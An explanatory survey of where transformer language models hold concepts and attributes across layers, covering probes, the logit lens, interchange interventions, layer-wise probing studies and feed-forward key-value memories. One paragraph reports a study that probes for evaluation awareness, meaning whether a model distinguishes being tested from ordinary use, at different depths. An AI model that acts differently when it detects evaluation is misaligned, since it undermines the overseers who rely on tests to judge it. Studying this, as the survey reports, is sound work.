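# Where transformer language models hold concepts and attributes, layer by layer, and how benchmarks affect the answer

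## Layers, attributes and three senses of localisation

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. It has a stack of layers, 16 in some small models and 80 in some large ones, and each layer updates the same set of numbers. Given the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", a competent model ranks "Europe" first, so the fact that Paris is in Europe must enter the computation somewhere in the stack. Researchers who study localisation try to find the layer at which a model holds a given piece of information, and the layer at which they could alter it without disturbing other information. Their work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that examines a model's internal computations as well as its outputs.

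### From prompt to prediction

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments, and then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool that lets beginners look inside language models. In Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, each vector contains 4,096 numbers.

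Every layer, or block, has two parts, attention and a feed-forward layer (or MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. At each position the model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the query with the keys, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the value vectors in those proportions. A position may draw only on itself and earlier positions. The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector h by a matrix W₁ that spreads it over a larger set of numbers, passes each number through a nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂ that restores the original width. The full formula is W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are constants learned in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the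 field, describes a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward layers often transform features and retrieve facts.

Neither part overwrites what it receives. Each adds its output to the vector already there, and the running total at a position is the residual stream. With h for the vector and ℓ for the layer, and leaving out a rescaling step that engineers call layer normalisation:

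h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

The vector at any layer is therefore the initial token vector plus everything the attention and feed-forward parts have added so far. Whatever layer 3 adds is still in the sum at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it, even if no layer uses it.

In "Paris is in the continent of", the vectors at "Paris" are the same as they would be if the prompt were about the timezone, because the model can't use later words when it computes them. If the model gathers facts about Paris at that position, it does so without information about which attribute is requested. It predicts the next token from the last position, the word "of", where attention has to bring in the necessary information from earlier positions. After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at "of" by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and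 converts the scores into probabilities.

### Entities, attributes and shared neurons

Paris is an entity, continent is one of its attributes, and Europe is the value of that attribute. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity alone, list six attributes for cities: country, language, latitude, longitude, timezone and continent. They look for all six in the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name, where earlier studies had suggested that a model gathers what it holds about the entity. (For "Paris" that token is the fragment "is" that ends the name, not the verb after it.)

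Networks rarely use one neuron for the continent and another for the language. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Papers also differ in what they call a neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reserves the word for the numbers just after the nonlinear function in a feed-forward layer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), another interpretability benchmark, uses it for any single entry of a hidden vector.

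Part of the explanation may be that a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so that some features must share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explores this hypothesis. Barez and colleagues caution that it remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They also point out that no operation in the residual stream singles out individual entries, so a concept may lie along any direction, even if the network has no more features than dimensions.

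Suppose, for example, that a model represented a city's continent as the sum of two entries and its language as their difference. If it stored Paris as (3, 1) and Tokyo as (5, 5), the sum would be 4 for Paris and 10 for Tokyo, and the difference would be 2 for Paris and 0 for Tokyo. Each entry changes when either attribute changes, so it looks polysemantic, but the sum depends only on the continent and the difference only on the language. Researchers therefore look for features as directions, which are fixed weighted sums of the entries, or as subspaces, which combine several directions. This search can miss some features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

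### Reading an attribute off a layer

A researcher who reports that a model "represents the continent at layer 10" may mean only that one can read a city's continent from the vectors at that layer. They may instead mean that the model's later computation uses what those vectors hold, or that one can change the continent there without changing the city's other attributes. These claims need different evidence and are easy to confuse.

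The usual test of readability is a probe, a small and typically linear classifier. Researchers run the model on prompts about many cities, save the vectors at one layer, and train the probe to predict each city's continent from them. If the probe succeeds on cities outside its training set, the vectors carry the information. High accuracy does not show that the model uses that information, although some researchers have taken it as a sign of how the model performs its own task, according to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021). *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical account, requires both that an internal state carry information and that the model be able to exploit it. It treats a successful probe as a simple test of both conditions, but a model may never use information that it is able to exploit.

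Vocabulary projection, or the logit lens, needs no training. It multiplies the vector at an intermediate layer by the model's own output matrix, as if that layer were the last, and shows which tokens score highest. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and found that the readings from GPT-2 converge more or less steadily on the final answer. But in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top reading is often just the input token in more than half the layers, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). The absence of "Europe" from the readings at layer 10 is therefore weak evidence that the continent is missing there, because the information may lie in directions that the output matrix does not pick up.

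### Testing whether the model uses it

Testing whether anything depends on a vector requires changing it. An interchange intervention does this by replacing part of the model's internal state with state from a run on another input. For example, a researcher runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and saves the layer-10 vector at the end of "Tokyo". The researcher then runs "Paris is in the continent of", replaces the layer-10 vector at the end of "Paris" with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia", the vector at that site carried information that the answer depends on. In a real example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 vector at the word "Tower" projects to "France" first and "Paris" third. When they moved it into the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the output changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

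"Activation patching" is a more common term than "interchange intervention", but a broader one. Mueller and colleagues point out that it also covers setting a vector to zero or adding noise to it, whereas an interchange intervention uses only values that the model produces on some input.

A site can pass the probe and fail this test. For example, a probe might read "Europe" without error from the vector at "Paris" after the last layer. But no attention step remains to carry information from "Paris" to "of", so replacing the vector with Tokyo's cannot change the prediction at "of". In lower layers, the replacement may or may not change the prediction, and only an experiment can show which.

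Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. They generated 28 dialogues in which two characters plan a research project. Each character had one of four levels of expertise, and neither stated their credentials. A probe for the partner's expertise did best at layer 8, with an accuracy of 0.79 against 0.25 for guessing, and fell close to chance by layer 40. They then took pairs of dialogues, added the difference between their vectors at one layer, and measured how far this moved a readout at the last layer, on a scale from zero (no effect) to one (full effect). The effect was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36. Some of this rise is expected, because a change made closer to the readout passes through fewer layers, and the effect is about one by construction when the change is made at the readout layer itself. The near-zero value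 at layer 8 is harder to explain this way, and patches there also left the model's most probable next tokens almost unchanged. The study covers only one model and a small synthetic corpus.

A probe can also find the wrong direction at the right layer. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports that trying to steer a model's handling of syntax by pushing its vectors along a direction a probe had found had no effect at any strength. Replacing one sentence's whole vector with another's did have an effect at particular layers. The probe had apparently found a direction that correlates with the syntactic property but that the output doesn't depend on.

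### Changing one attribute and no other

Replacing a whole vector transfers everything the model holds about Tokyo at that site, including the continent. To move the continent alone, researchers need a featurizer. Mueller and colleagues define a featurizer as an invertible function that maps a hidden vector into a new set of coordinates, and a feature as a chosen subset of those coordinates. The researcher applies the function to both cities' vectors, copies the chosen coordinates from Tokyo's to Paris's, maps the result back, and resumes the model's computation. In the two-number example, the featurizer computes the sum and the difference. Combining Tokyo's sum (10) with Paris's difference (2) produces a new vector, (6, 4), with Tokyo's continent and Paris's language.

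Featurizers used in practice range from a learned rotation to a sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to rewrite a vector as a few active features from a large dictionary. Unlike a rotation, an autoencoder is usually not exactly invertible, and Huang and colleagues warn that the larger its reconstruction error, the less faithful the method is to the model under study.

A second prompt, "People in Paris speak", shows whether the exchange stayed within bounds. Suppose a probe reads "Europe" correctly at three different layers, and a researcher exchanges what looks like the continent feature at each of them. The outcomes could be these:

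| What is true of the layer | "Paris is in the continent of" | "People in Paris speak" |
|---|---|---|
| The continent is readable, but the answer does not depend on it there | Europe | French |
| The answer depends on it, but the feature also carries the language | Asia | Japanese |
| The researcher can change the continent alone | Asia | French |

"French" in the right-hand column is weak evidence by itself, since an exchange that does nothing also leaves the language unchanged. Both prompts have to produce the intended answer. A failure does not always count against the method, however. Country determines continent, for instance, and a model may not be able to represent Paris as being in Japan and also in Europe. Huang and colleagues found country and language hard to separate in Llama2-7B with every supervised method they tried.

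### Comparing layers across models

Layer 16 is the top of a 16-layer model, the midpoint of Llama2-7B and a fifth of the way up an 80-layer model. Researchers therefore often quote relative depth, the layer's number divided by the total, which here gives 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2. (Some papers, such as *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), count layers from zero and divide by one less than the total, so the first layer gets 0 and the last gets 1.) In Okamoto and Sarti's experiment, the probe did best at a relative depth of 0.10, and the causal effect reached 0.86 at a depth of 0.45.

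There is decent evidence that relative depth is a meaningful scale for comparing models. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) fed 2,048 web texts to 24 open-weight models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each text and each layer, they recorded which ten other texts produced the most similar vectors, and they counted two layers as alike if they gave the same neighbours. Across models, the most similar layers tended to lie at proportional depths, but the fit was loose. When they compared an 80-layer model with a 32-layer one, the early layers matched almost one to one, while the larger model's middle layers corresponded to far fewer layers in the smaller one. Relative depth would pair layer 10 of the large model with layer 4 of the small one, but their comparison puts it nearer to layer 10.

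Models with similar geometry may also represent a particular attribute at different depths. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports on probes that distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary use. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the probes worked best at relative depths of 0.96 and 0.97 in the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but at 0.021 and 0.031 in those with 14 and 32 billion. In the two Llama 3.2 models, they worked best in the middle layers. Most of the evidence on attributes comes from small models, so it may not apply to larger ones. Huang and colleagues used one model with 7 billion parameters, and Mueller and colleagues used four open-weight models with between 117 million and 8 billion.

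How do the readability, use and separability of an attribute vary with depth, and how much of that variation comes from the way they are measured? In every study, researchers choose a token, a set of layers, a list of attributes and a score before they measure anything, and each choice can favour some layers over others. Huang and colleagues searched only the last entity token, and acknowledge that a model may spread an attribute over several tokens or layers. The way scores are summarised across layers also matters. In Mueller and colleagues' multiple-choice tasks, exchanging the full vector succeeded at some layers but did poorly on average, so the method would rank quite differently in a table of best layers than in a table of averages.

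## Probing studies: what can be read out at each depth

In a layer-wise probing study, researchers train a separate probe at every layer and compare the scores. To find where a city's continent is most readable, they might save each layer's vectors for 2,000 city names, train one probe per layer on 1,600 of the cities, and score each probe on the other 400. A 32-layer model yields 32 scores, which they plot against depth. Many studies then reduce the curve to one number, either the layer with the highest score or an average layer weighted by the scores.

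### Control tasks and untrained models

A high probe score means little without a comparison, because the probe may have memorised the labels. A linear probe on Llama2-7B has 4,096 weights, enough to fit almost any labels for 1,600 cities, including random ones. Testing on unseen cities catches most of this memorisation, but not if the same city appears in both the training and test sets. To measure the problem, researchers run a control task in which they shuffle the labels among the cities, so that Paris might count as Asian, and retrain the probe on the same vectors. The model cannot have learned the shuffled labels, so any success on them comes from the probe and the split. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real labels minus its score on the shuffled ones.

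Shuffling labels does not expose every shortcut. City names in one region often share endings, so a probe could guess the continent from the spelling. Shuffling breaks that link too, so selectivity would still look high. An untrained model with the same architecture but random weights is more useful here, because its vectors carry the spelling in scrambled form and nothing about geography. If a probe reads the continent almost as well from these vectors as from the trained model's, training added little. The token vectors that enter the first layer can serve as a similar baseline.

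### The BERT ordering and its revision

The best-known ordering of layers concerns BERT, an encoder model, which sees the words on both sides of each position and learns by filling in gaps. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, probed it on eight labelling tasks, from parts of speech to coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). They let a probe draw on all layers at once and recorded which layers it weighted most. They also trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the one before, and recorded the gain from each added layer. With Pₗ for the probe that sees everything up to layer ℓ:

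Δₗ = Score(Pₗ) − Score(Pₗ₋₁)

expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δₗ / Σ Δₗ

Both measures gave the same broad order: parts of speech, phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference. Older language-processing software ran roughly the same steps in the same order.

The two measures gave different depths, however. In the 24-layer version of BERT, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples, which a probe can classify using shallow statistics. They also found that syntactic information is concentrated in a few layers, whereas the weights for some semantic tasks were close to uniform across the model. For those tasks, an average layer reveals very little about where the information is.

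Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the measurements but disputed the interpretation. They objected that the tasks differ in how much text an example spans. A dependency may link two words ten tokens apart, while a person's name may cover only two tokens. For several tasks, the expected layer rose with the span. When they compared examples of similar length, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities in every length range. But if all the dependencies are long and all the entities are short, the order reverses. By varying the mix of lengths in the test data, they could obtain 196 different rankings of seven tasks.

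BERT may still have an ordering, but researchers can't infer it from raw averages. Studies of attributes face a similar risk, since some kinds of entity have longer names than others and a model may need extra layers to assemble the longer ones.

### Word meaning in ten models

*Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) reports a much broader comparison, covering 58 features of English words. Most are human ratings, such as how pleasant a word is (its valence) or how concrete, or measures of how quickly people recognise it. Others are counts of how often it occurs. The study probed five encoders with 304 to 570 million parameters and five decoders (models that predict the next token) with 14 to 32 billion. The decoders included Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, making this one of the few studies to probe models much larger than the smallest open-weight ones.

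They extracted each word's vector in three ways: from the word alone, from the word in the sentence "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and by averaging its vectors over 50 sentences sampled from web text. For every combination of feature, model, layer and extraction method, they fitted a ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, to random subsets of 4,000 words. They measured the probe's R², the share of the variation in unseen words' ratings that it predicts, and subtracted the R² of a probe trained on shuffled ratings to get its selectivity. To summarise how selectivity varied with depth, they averaged the layers' relative depths, weighting each layer by how far its selectivity exceeded the minimum across layers.

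Word frequency and related lexical properties peaked early, before valence, concreteness and other emotional, sensory and social features. This order was broadly similar across models. When the vectors came from averaged contexts, the rank correlation between any two models exceeded 0.30, and for some pairs of the same type it exceeded 0.70. A correlation of 0.30 is modest, so an encoder and a decoder may differ considerably on individual features. The feature list is also somewhat redundant, with ten measures of frequency, but the order remained similar across models when Tikhomirova and Wulff removed the frequency and contextual-diversity measures.

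The positions of the peaks were less stable than their order. Words presented alone gave uneven selectivity curves with later peaks. With context, the curves were flatter, and large parts of the network kept 80 to 90% of the best layer's selectivity. Context also made all 58 features more readable, with a median gain in selectivity of 0.112. Tikhomirova and Wulff judge the differences between extraction methods to be about as large as those between models. When a curve is flat, small fluctuations can decide which layer has the highest selectivity, so "the feature peaks at layer 14" may be true but misleading about where the feature can be read.

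### Intermediate and final layers

Researchers have often taken the vector for a word or text from the final layer. In Tikhomirova and Wulff's data, the final layer did not have the highest selectivity for any feature in any model. In decoders, the best layer was in the final fifth of the layers in only 0.86% of cases by selectivity and 0.52% by raw R².

In encoders, the top fifth of layers held 7.41% of the best layers by selectivity but 29.66% by raw R², more than the 20% that an even spread would give. The difference probably comes from the control score, which is subtracted from raw R² to give selectivity. Probes trained on shuffled ratings had R² values between −0.58 and −0.01, because a probe that has fitted noise predicts worse than the plain average. Subtracting these negative values raises selectivity, and raises it most for layers whose probes overfit badly on shuffled ratings.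 Upper layers in encoders may therefore do worse on selectivity partly because of this correction.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found the same pattern on a different kind of task. They tested whole-text vectors from every layer of several models, including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba (which is not a transformer), on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Comparing the best of many layers with one fixed layer biases the result towards the best layer, but average scores also rise towards the middle and fall at the end, which chance would not produce across 32 tasks.

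Skean and colleagues base their explanation on an entropy measure of how widely a set of vectors spreads. If pᵢ is the share of the total variation that lies along the i-th main direction, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is low when a few directions account for most of the variation. In decoders it falls sharply in the middle layers. They suggest that these layers discard low-level detail while keeping what the tasks need, and that the last layer specialises in the training objective. This is plausible but incomplete, because their framework also links higher entropy to more robust representations. Low entropy in the middle layers therefore does not by itself predict the best scores there.

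Related evidence comes from research that compares language models with brain recordings. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes one analysis of multilingual models in which correlations across languages grew until about three quarters of the way through the layers and then declined.

A decline in a decoder's last layers is unsurprising, since few attention steps remain to carry a city's attributes to later positions. Tikhomirova and Wulff also caution that the information may still be there when a linear probe recovers less of it.

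### Do harder concepts become readable later?

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, proposed that models acquire simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers. They trained linear probes on nine yes-or-no datasets and nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They then sorted the datasets by the shape of the accuracy curves. As a separate measure of difficulty, they put the same questions to three instruction-tuned models and averaged the accuracy of the answers:

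| Dataset | What the model has to judge | Accuracy when asked | Pattern of the probe curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinflip | Whether a coin is still heads up | 0.59 | Hard |
| CommonClaim | Truth of common-knowledge claims | 0.65 | Readable in shallow layers |
| Sarcasm | Whether a headline is sarcastic | 0.66 | Sudden rise at intermediate layers |
| StrategyQA | Questions with implicit reasoning steps | 0.70 | Hard |
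| CounterFact | Truth of factual statements | 0.71 | Hard |
| HateEval | Whether a tweet is hate speech | 0.76 | Readable in shallow layers |
| STSA | Sentiment of film-review sentences | 0.91 | Sudden rise at intermediate layers |
| Cities | Whether a city is in a given country | 0.92 | Sudden rise at intermediate layers |
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 0.94 | Sudden rise at intermediate layers |

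Jin and colleagues report a significant correlation between the two measures, and the three datasets they call hard have fairly low accuracies. But the match is far from exact. CommonClaim is the second-hardest dataset by direct questioning, yet its probe curves settle in the shallow layers, before those of the three easiest datasets. A curve can also settle early because later layers add nothing, so settling early does not necessarily mean early understanding.

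The classification is also partly circular. A dataset counts as easy if probes do well at shallow or middle depth, and as complex if probes succeed only in deeper layers or not at all, so the labels guarantee some link between complexity and depth. Scores on StrategyQA don't reliably exceed 0.7 at any layer, and scores on both StrategyQA and Coinflip peak in the middle of the models, so these datasets are poor examples of concepts that need the deepest layers.

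Their summary statistics also need careful reading. The "jumping point" is the first layer whose accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer below. A curve that climbs from 0.50 to 0.95 in ten equal proportional steps gains under 7% per layer, so it has no jumping point. The "converging point" is the last layer at which accuracy changes by less than 3%. By that definition, any curve that levels off has its converging point at the top of the model. Yet they report early converging points for several datasets, so the reported values must follow a different rule. The finding that larger models converge at lower relative depths depends on the rule actually used.

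Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, controlled the material more closely. He gave the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B short texts that differed in how many items a reader has to relate. Probes for a property of one object, such as whether an apple is edible, did best in layers 2 to 7. Probes for relations between two items, such as whether an animal would eat a food, did best in layers 8 to 12. For analogies, he compared "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" with a version that swaps the last two nouns. A reader can reject the swapped version only by comparing both pairs. Probes for analogies peaked in layers 10 to 15. This better supports a link between complexity and depth, although the ranges for relations and analogies overlap.

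He then added about 100 words of filler and read the vector at the last filler word. The peaks moved to deeper layers, even though the attribute was the same. In this test, depth reflects how far information has travelled as well as how abstract it is, so the choice of token can shift a peak.

### The double peak in larger models

When Bogdan repeated the tests on the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the curves for relations and analogies had two peaks, at layers 12 to 16 and layers 25 to 33. The peaks were clearer in the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts than in the residual stream.

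This result is preliminary because it comes from a single-author preprint and a forum post. According to the forum post, the pattern recurred in Qwen-2.5-72B, another 80-layer model, but not in DeepSeek-V2.5, a 236-billion-parameter model that routes each token through only some of its feed-forward networks. Two models are too few to establish an effect of scale, and they differ from the small Llama in training as well as size.

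Bogdan noticed that readings of the sentences buried under filler improved as the short-text readings dipped. He suggests that abstraction may rise, fall and rise again, or that large models may run two hierarchies in parallel, but probes alone can't distinguish between these explanations. It is also unclear which peak is the new one. The upper peak (0.31 to 0.41) matches the small model's peak for relations (0.29 to 0.43) by relative depth, but the lower peak is the closer match by layer number. Wolfram and Schein's comparison of 80-layer and 32-layer models suggests that layer number is the better guide in the early layers.

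In another study of analogies, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) found that when models answer correctly, information about attributes and relations passes through the middle and upper layers. This result concerns how information moves, so it doesn't directly contradict a peak in readability at an earlier layer.

### Correcting a score that rises with depth

Some measures increase with depth for reasons unrelated to the concept. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, looked for directions that respond to what a sentence means but not to how someone words it. They started from 1,400 sentences such as "What is the official language of France?" and wrote paraphrases of each, along with variants that change the meaning, such as "What is the national currency of France?" At each layer they subtracted the original's vector from each variant's. For a direction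 v, they computed

λ(v) = (variation along v when the meaning changes) / (variation along v under paraphrase)

and kept the directions with the largest values. This differs from an ordinary probe because it needs no attribute labels, only the knowledge of which sentences mean the same.

The leading values of λ generally rose with depth, but part of the rise may be an artefact of vector length. There are far fewer paraphrases than dimensions, so paraphrases do not vary at all along many directions, and Dasgupta and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Along those directions, doubling the length of every vector would quadruple λ without making meanings any easier to tell apart. Residual-stream vectors tend to grow as layers add to them, which would raise the raw values in deep layers.

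To reduce this bias, they divide each value by the sum of the positive values in its layer before selecting layers. The strongest separation then appears in the middle-to-late layers. The correction is sensible, but the score now measures how far a few directions dominate within a layer, so a layer with one weak direction can outscore a layer with five strong ones. The published layer profile is also a single example from one Llama model, although other parts of the study cover nine models of 4 to 16 billion parameters.

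They also tested whether the output depends on these directions by swapping that part of the last token's vector between sentences. In Llama-3-8B, swapping with a paraphrase barely changed the next-token probabilities (a divergence of 0.04). Swapping with a sentence from the same group but with a different meaning changed them more (0.36), and swapping with an unrelated sentence changed them most (0.99). This is evidence that the directions affect the output, but the contrast is partly due to how they were chosen. They chose directions along which paraphrases barely differ, so swapping between paraphrases changes the vector only slightly.

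### Probe capacity, data splits and the limits of the inference

Probe accuracy can peak many layers earlier or later depending on the type of probe. Suppose that a probe can work out a city's continent at layer 3 only by combining two directions nonlinearly, and that by layer 12 the model has recoded it along a single direction. A linear probe would peak at layer 12, while a small neural network might do equally well at layer 3. Both results are valid, but the linear probe measures how directly accessible the information is. With enough capacity, a probe can also work out an attribute that the model never represented explicitly, which is why Tikhomirova and Wulff used only linear probes. Even a linear probe's capacity can vary with depth, because a given penalty on large weights restricts the probe less when the vectors are longer. Researchers therefore need to rescale the vectors or tune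 the penalty separately at each layer.

The split between training and test data matters just as much. In one experiment, Bogdan predicted how likely people thought it was to find an object in a scene, such as a tractor on a farm. He kept all examples of the same object on one side of the split. Otherwise, at any layer where "tractor" is readable, the probe could learn that tractors tend to get high ratings. The relation would then appear to peak closer to the early layers, where single objects are easiest to read. He used an even stricter split in the food test, training on herbivores and testing on carnivores or the reverse.

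Small test sets make probe accuracy noisy. Jin and colleagues held out a fifth of each dataset, which left 100 test examples for Coinflip and a standard error of about five percentage points near chance. Differences of that size are weak evidence that two layers really differ. Choosing the best layer on the test data also inflates that layer's score.

A probe that passes these checks shows that a simple readout can recover the attribute from those vectors, on that kind of text and at that token. It does not show that this layer computed the attribute, which an earlier layer may have done, or that later layers use it. Tenney and colleagues acknowledged the second limit in their own results, and added that a probe's failure to find a pattern does not prove its absence. Okamoto and Sarti found that their most readable layer had almost no effect on the output, in the same Llama model where Bogdan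 found two peaks. Bogdan's probes cannot show whether the model's answers depend on the relation at layer 14, layer 30, both or neither, but interchange interventions at those layers could.

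## Feed-forward layers: evidence of semantic content

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so a probe that reads the continent of Paris from the stream doesn't show which component supplied it. Feed-forward layers are an obvious candidate because they hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer layer (8d² against 4d² for attention, where d is the length of the residual-stream vector). They are also easy to decompose, because the output of each is a sum of fixed vectors whose coefficients depend on the input.

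### Keys and values

Without its constant terms, one can rewrite the feed-forward formula as

FF(x) = f(x Kᵀ) V

where x is the vector at one token position, f is the nonlinear function, and K and V are the matrices W₁ and W₂, arranged to have the same number of rows, typically 4d. Each row of K is a key kᵢ, and the matching row of V is a value vᵢ. Multiplying out gives

FF(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

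The coefficient mᵢ is large when x points in the direction of the key. In many models, f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a key that points away from x contributes nothing.

For example, a layer might have two keys, k₁ = (1, 1) and k₂ = (−1, 1), and two values, v₁ = (0.5, 0) and v₂ = (0, 2). For x = (2, 1), the products with the keys are 3 and −1. The negative product becomes 0, so the coefficients are 3 and 0. The layer adds 3v₁ = (1.5, 0) to the residual stream, which changes from (2, 1) to (3.5, 1). For x = (1, 3), the coefficients are 4 and 2, and the layer adds 4v₁ + 2v₂ = (2, 4). A feed-forward layer could supply a city's continent in the same way, with a key that matches the vectors at the names of European cities and a value that points in the direction for Europe.

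*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) reports that the inventors of the transformer had already pointed out the resemblance between feed-forward layers and attention. But attention computes its keys and values from the prompt and makes its weights sum to one, whereas a feed-forward layer learns its keys and values in training and does not require its coefficients to sum to one. The algebra also holds for a network with random weights, so only experiments can show whether the keys match anything meaningful.

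### Which texts activate a key

Geva, Schuster and colleagues ran the first detailed experiments in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). They used a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters and 4,096 keys per layer, which was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. They drew ten keys at random from each layer (160 in total). For each key, they computed its coefficient at every word of every training sentence and kept the 25 sentence beginnings with the highest coefficients. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 and labelled each pattern shallow (such as a repeated phrase) or semantic (a repeated topic).

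The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted some pattern. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9 and were often just a shared last word. The top examples for one key in layer 1 all ended in "substitutes". Semantic patterns became more prominent at a relative depth of about 0.6, in layers 10 to 16, where the top examples for one key were about television shows but had no obvious wording in common. Some keys combined both kinds of pattern. One in layer 6 matched military texts ending in "base" or "bases".

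Geva and colleagues also ran a test that did not rely on human judgement. They took 100 keys per layer, deleted the first, last or a random word from each key's top 50 examples, and recomputed the coefficient. Deleting the last word changed the coefficient less in the upper layers than in the lower ones. This fits the annotations, but it shows only that upper-layer keys depend less on the last word. A key that matched a fixed phrase a few words back would behave the same way.

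### What the top examples leave out

A key's 25 strongest examples may not represent everything that activates it. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input gives between 10% and 50% of a layer's keys a positive coefficient, so the average key is active on at least a tenth of inputs, which is about ten million positions in the training text. A key whose top examples are about television may also respond, more weakly, to many unrelated things. The threshold of three matches in 25 is low too, and the students did not annotate random sets of sentences for comparison.

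Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* and found clear patterns much less often than Geva and colleagues did. They sampled 50 feed-forward neurons from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, near the middle of the model. (A neuron here is one key with its value, and its activation is the coefficient.) One annotator looked at the ten texts that activated each neuron most strongly and judged eight neurons conceptual, six superficial and 36 uninterpretable. Much of the difference is probably because the annotator had to classify each neuron as a whole, whereas Geva and colleagues counted any pattern that covered three examples. The models and texts also differ.

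One reply to the objection is that the strongest activations matter most at any one position, since a value's contribution is proportional to its coefficient. But millions of weak activations may matter more in total. A more informative test is whether a description of the neuron predicts its activity on new text. Ye and colleagues had a language model describe each neuron from texts that activated it and then predict, from the description alone, where the neuron would be active in other texts. Neurons in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B scored 0.710 on average, and neurons in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.751. Neurons in randomly initialised versions of the two models scored 0.679 and 0.656. The trained models' advantage is small, and in both cases it is less than the uncertainty on each score, about 0.25.

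Descriptions can also fit a neuron's activity without identifying how the neuron affects the output. When Jing Huang and others checked machine-written descriptions of neurons in 2023, even the most confident ones had high error rates, and interventions based on them had little or no effect, according to *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

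### Reading values through the output matrix

Geva and colleagues used vocabulary projection to find out what each value contributes. They multiplied the value by the model's output matrix, then compared the top-scoring token with the word that followed the input that most strongly activated the corresponding key. The token and the word almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11, agreement rose quickly to 3.5%.

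Geva and colleagues compare this with 0.0004% for a random token, but that is a weak baseline. "The" alone makes up several per cent of English text, so a value with "the" as its top token could match about as often. Individual cases are more convincing. One value in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and 92% of its key's top 50 examples continued with "part", as in "owing in large part". This value was among the 100 that most strongly favoured a single token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. Even among these 100, 54 had a top token that followed none of their key's top 50 examples.

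A value may promote a family of related words without its top token being the next word. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, tested this in the same 16-layer model and in the 12-layer GPT-2. They again drew ten values from each layer, and annotators looked for concepts shared by at least four of each value's 30 top-scoring tokens. One GPT-2 value promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", along with "burgers" and "sushi". This time they included a control, random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real values:

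| Share of top tokens that fit a concept | 16-layer model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned values | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |

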